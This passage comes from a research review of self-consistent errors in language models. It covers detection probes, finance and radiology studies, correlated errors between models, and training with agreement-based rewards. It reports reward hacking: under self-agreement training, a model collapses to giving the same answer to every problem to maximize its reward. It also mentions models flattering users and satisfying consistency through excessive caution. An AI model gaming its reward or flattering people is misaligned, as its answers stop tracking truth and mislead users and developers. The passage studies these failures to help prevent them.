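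Tan and colleagues then tested how well existing methods detect each kind. One test set mixed right answers with self-consistent errors, and the other mixed right answers with the same number of inconsistent errors. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy over ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
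| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe of the model | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probes of the model and a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The fall in semantic entropy's score, from 0.88 to 0.46, follows almost directly from the definition. If the samples agree on every wrong answer, no right answer can have lower entropy than a wrong one, so the method can at best give them equal entropy. The result is more informative for the probe, a small classifier that learns to recognize errors from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe's score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so stable errors also look more like right answers inside the model, though not exactly like them.

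The proposed remedy adds a second probe that uses another model's activations as that model processes the question and the first model's answer. Across four models and both datasets, this raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86. When the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the other, the average rose from 0.75 to 0.83. The method requires access to the models' internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong, so users of most commercial models can't apply it.

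Tan and colleagues attribute the gain to differences between models. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. But the gain may instead come from the larger model's greater knowledge. In one test, the size of the second model mattered more than its family. When the team used Qwen2.5 72B to check Qwen2.5 7B, AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.869, and the best combination gave the smaller model's own probe no weight. A 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.879, while a 3-billion-parameter one reached only 0.845.

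### Most errors pass, yet few accepted answers are wrong

A test set with a fixed mix of right and wrong answers doesn't show how many of the answers users accept will be wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured this for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded. They took 200 questions from each of four finance datasets. Two of the datasets come from the exams for Chartered Financial Analysts (CFA), one comes from the exam for Chartered Market Technicians, and the fourth, FinQA, requires calculations from financial tables.

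The team changed the questions in ten ways. For multiple-choice questions, they reordered the options, relabelled them or reworded the wrong ones. They also paraphrased, translated or negated the question, swapped symmetric conditions, added true background or irrelevant text, or varied the instructions for reasoning. Each kind of change produced three variants, and an observation combines the original answer with the answers to those three. The study's 23,170 observations come from only 800 questions, so a question that a model always gets wrong can appear many times.

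Consistency here is one minus the entropy of the answers, scaled to run from zero to one, and a score of at least 0.8 counts as high.

| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

The paper emphasizes that 60% of all errors had high consistency. But 90% of all observations had high consistency, so if consistency had no link to correctness, 90% of the errors would have had it too. An answer with low consistency was almost six times as likely to be wrong as one with high consistency.

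Out of 10,000 answers, the filter would accept about 8,970, of which 520 (5.8%) would be wrong. It would reject about 1,030, of which 350 would be wrong and 680 right. It therefore cuts the error rate by a third, but it misses 60% of the errors and discards about two right answers for every wrong one it catches. Its AUROC as an error detector is 0.66. The 5.8% is relevant to someone deciding whether to trust one accepted answer, and the 60% to someone who filters a large batch and then treats what remains as verified.

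Zhang and colleagues also argue that the result barely depends on the threshold, but much of this stability comes from their scoring formula. If one of four answers differs, the score is 0.59, and only complete agreement scores higher. So on multiple-choice questions with all three variants, every threshold from 0.6 to 1 selects the same observations.

The paper reports that 78% of the high-consistency errors were identical across all variants, but the true share is probably higher because the check for identical answers apparently didn't work on numerical answers. The 942 identical errors equal the total number of high-consistency errors from the three multiple-choice datasets, and the other 271 equal the total from FinQA, where the answers are numerical. A faulty check would also explain why the paper lists none of the 67 errors with added irrelevant text as identical, if only FinQA questions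 received that change.

FinQA also had the largest share of errors at high consistency, 83%, compared with 48% for the easier CFA exam. This is surprising, because an open numerical question leaves room for many different wrong answers. A model may misread a table the same way each time, or the reference answer may be wrong or use different rounding.

### What makes an error stable

Tan and colleagues suggest that stable errors may come from common misconceptions in the training text or from biases introduced by later training, but they tested neither explanation. The first is plausible, because a model trained to predict text will tend to repeat a claim that most of its sources make. Such an error would probably persist across repeated sampling, rewording and a change of interface. Researchers could test this directly by training similar models with and without a planted false claim and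 comparing their answers, but none of the studies here did.

Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, as may be true on CRAG and GPQA. Zhang and colleagues treat the professional exams' answers as unambiguous and didn't check whether the keys were wrong where the models made stable errors. The best place to start checking would be the 282 cases that both models got wrong.

The evidence for misleading cues is stronger. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again after a short preamble. In one preamble, a child asks for help with a school project. The other contains a few spelling mistakes and introduces two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test. The models sometimes switched to a wrong answer, and between 10% and 40% of these errors had high certainty.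 Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most probable token, and semantic entropy.

High-certainty errors, where certainty is the first token's probability, also recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, 28% of the questions with such an error under at least one preamble had one under both, compared with 5% for randomly chosen sets of errors. Missing knowledge can't explain these errors, because the model was able to give the correct answers. The Alice and Bob preamble is a slightly odd test because it presents Bob as the weaker student, and a model might imitate him. The child's preamble doesn't have this problem.

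The cause of an error determines which check can find it. Sampling the same prompt again would miss many errors caused by a preamble, but asking the question without the preamble would expose them. Both checks would probably miss an error caused by a false belief. Simhi and colleagues excluded false beliefs from their study, so their result doesn't show how common those are.

A single distracting sentence can have a similar effect to a preamble. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions, each with a clinician's explanation that supported the right answer. Adding one distracting sentence lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.5% and raised the share of questions with a stable and dangerous error from 1.6% to 2.3%. An error counted as dangerous if it could harm a patient,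 and as stable if repeated samples scored at least 0.8 for agreement. The effect is small, but the added sentence was the only difference between the two conditions.

Without supporting text, two thirds of the dangerous errors were stable. The average agreement score was 94.9% for right answers and 87.8% for high-risk wrong ones. Adding a report from an automated search raised accuracy from 73.5% to 78.1%, but the rate of stable, dangerous errors stayed at 8.0%. Every sample used the same report, so a misleading report could push them all towards the same mistake.

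The evidence on training that concentrates a model's answers is less direct. Simhi and colleagues found that, after the child's preamble, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a certainty of at least 0.9. Like Nakkiran and colleagues' results, this comparison shows that later training makes models more certain, but not which errors that training creates and which it only makes more stable.

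### Does a second model help?

Checking a model's answers against another model's can miss stable errors, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

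Models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. When a model grades others by comparing their answers with its own, it overstates the accuracy of weaker models because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct.

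Agreement between models is still informative at a 60% match rate. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss. An answer they agree on is right 96% of the time if they miss questions independently, and 87% of the time if they miss exactly the same questions. Both figures are above 80%, but the gain is much smaller in the second case.

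The finance study is closer to the second case. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 observations they had in common, 3.5 times the 45 that the paper estimates for independent errors. This ratio may understate the overlap, because the 45 seems to cover all shared errors, consistent or not. The two models shared 282 errors of any kind, 6.3 times the estimate. Some questions are harder for every model, so shared errors above the estimate don't always mean a shared misconception.

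Combining models could detect some of these failures, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that it doesn't is too strong. Stable errors made up about 5% of each model's observations, which would be about 225 of the 4,264. If that estimate is right, the other model shared roughly 70% of them, and comparing the two could have exposed much of the remainder. This overlap is far higher than the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found, but they compared models of very different sizes on other questions, and the second model probably answered many of those questions correctly.

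Voting among models can also look less useful than checking whether they disagree. Wind and colleagues tested four fixed groups of three models, and on average the vote was less accurate than the group's best member. Without supporting text, all three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. A vote also has to produce an answer when the best model is outnumbered. A system can instead abstain when the models disagree, which worked well in Chejarla's tests.

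### Rewarding agreement in training

If agreement predicts correctness, it could also replace the answer key in training. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, tried this with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. For each question, the model produces 64 answers. The most common one becomes the assumed right answer, and each output that matches it earns a reward of one. The team trained on the test questions themselves, but without their reference answers. These are accuracies in percent for single samples, before and after:

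| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains were large in mathematics and small or absent on GPQA Diamond, where agreement also predicts correctness less well. Some trained models beat the majority vote of the original model, which would be impossible if training only taught a model to repeat its own most common answers.

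Longer training can reverse the gains. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same reward to train Qwen2.5-Math 7B on 17,398 competition problems. At first, the model improved about as quickly as one trained with reference answers. Its accuracy on other tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward for agreement jumped. By the end, it wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. A model that gives the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward because its answers always agree.

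*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of a model repeating a wrong answer. After 846 steps of training on science questions with a reward for agreement among its samples, Qwen2.5 3B answered 0 to two unrelated problems. In one, its reasoning had already reached the correct mass of sugar, 68.4 grams. All its samples gave 0 as the final answer, so they all earned the full reward.

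Training can also make a model repeat a wrong answer to one question without giving that answer to every question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that rewarding the majority answer pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards one, even if that answer is wrong. Shafayat and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Accuracy stayed high, but on nearly every problem the model ended up giving the same answer at each attempt. Agreement could no longer identify its errors, because right and wrong answers were equally consistent.

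*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why training on wrong majority answers can still help at first. Each training step combines updates from a whole batch of questions, and in the paper's tests a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answers. If the majority answers are wrong in unrelated ways, their effects point in different directions and mostly cancel. With $B$ questions in a batch, the combined effect of unrelated errors grows like $\sqrt{B}$, while the useful part, which points in a common direction, grows like $B$, so the errors matter less in larger batches.

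They tested this by corrupting the correct rewards for Qwen3 1.7B and measuring the cosine between the direction of the resulting change and the original direction. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Whether the errors had something in common mattered much more than how many there were. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1, but it fell to 0.29 when the same share of errors followed a rule that favoured short wrong answers and penalized long right ones. At 31%, the cosine was negative.

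The same study found that rewarding agreement during training can correct stable errors on questions outside the training set. Before training, Qwen3 4B's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of these, about three times as many as resampling alone would correct. Over all of MATH-500, training with the agreement reward raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with reference answers raised it to 84.5%.

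These runs were short, covering only 5,120 problems (20 steps of 256 each). Shafayat and colleagues' model had worked through at least 6,400 problems, at 16 per step, when its accuracy peaked, so the two results don't conflict. Wilson and colleagues expect their method to fail where many questions share a misconception, but they didn't test such a case.

Some remedies help. Shafayat and colleagues found that a small set of problems with known answers, 1% of the training data, was enough to identify when to stop training. Training was also more stable when they used fixed majority answers from the original model, or only the easiest third of the problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that training succeeds early and then collapses, and that small datasets prevent the collapse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses outside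 tools to correct popular but false answers before the model learns from them. Other safeguards check whether right answers are disappearing from the vote, but according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### The case for optimizing consistency

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should nevertheless train models to be consistent. Standard training scores each output separately, and some failures are invisible that way. A model that flatters users may give one acceptable answer to someone who supports a policy and another to someone who opposes it. The fault appears only when someone compares the two. Training should therefore also score sets of related answers:

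$$\max_\theta\ \Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ for the ordinary training objective, such as matching good example responses. The function $\phi$ is 0 when related answers are consistent and −1 when they conflict, and $\lambda$ sets how much $\phi$ counts. Pres and colleagues argue that this training is practical because checking whether two answers conflict is much easier than writing consistent ones. Another model can do the checking, often without reference answers.

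They acknowledge that a model could satisfy $\phi$ in useless ways, such as by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. To prevent this, they propose either keeping the ordinary objective in place or adding consistency training at the end and limiting how far the model may drift from its earlier behaviour. They don't want perfect consistency, and they leave open how much capability the model might lose through the training. They also cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made flattery worse in models built for the purpose.

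Keeping the ordinary objective should prevent the worst collapse, because a model that answers 0 to everything would do badly on that objective's examples. Limiting drift from the original model is less certain to help, since Shafayat and colleagues' training already included a small penalty for drift and the model collapsed anyway. A stronger penalty might have prevented the collapse, but it might also have prevented some of the early gains.

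Neither safeguard corrects a stable false belief if the ordinary training data repeats it or doesn't mention it. A model that names Salesforce Tower however the question is worded already has the best possible score for $\phi$, so the consistency term won't change its answer. Requiring consistency with other facts, such as the heights of the two towers, could expose the mistake, but the model could resolve the conflict by changing the height it had right. In one of Pres and colleagues' examples, a model learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan and then rejects statements that contradict this. Japan has had four emperors since Meiji, so a model could meet the consistency requirement perfectly while rejecting true statements about all four.
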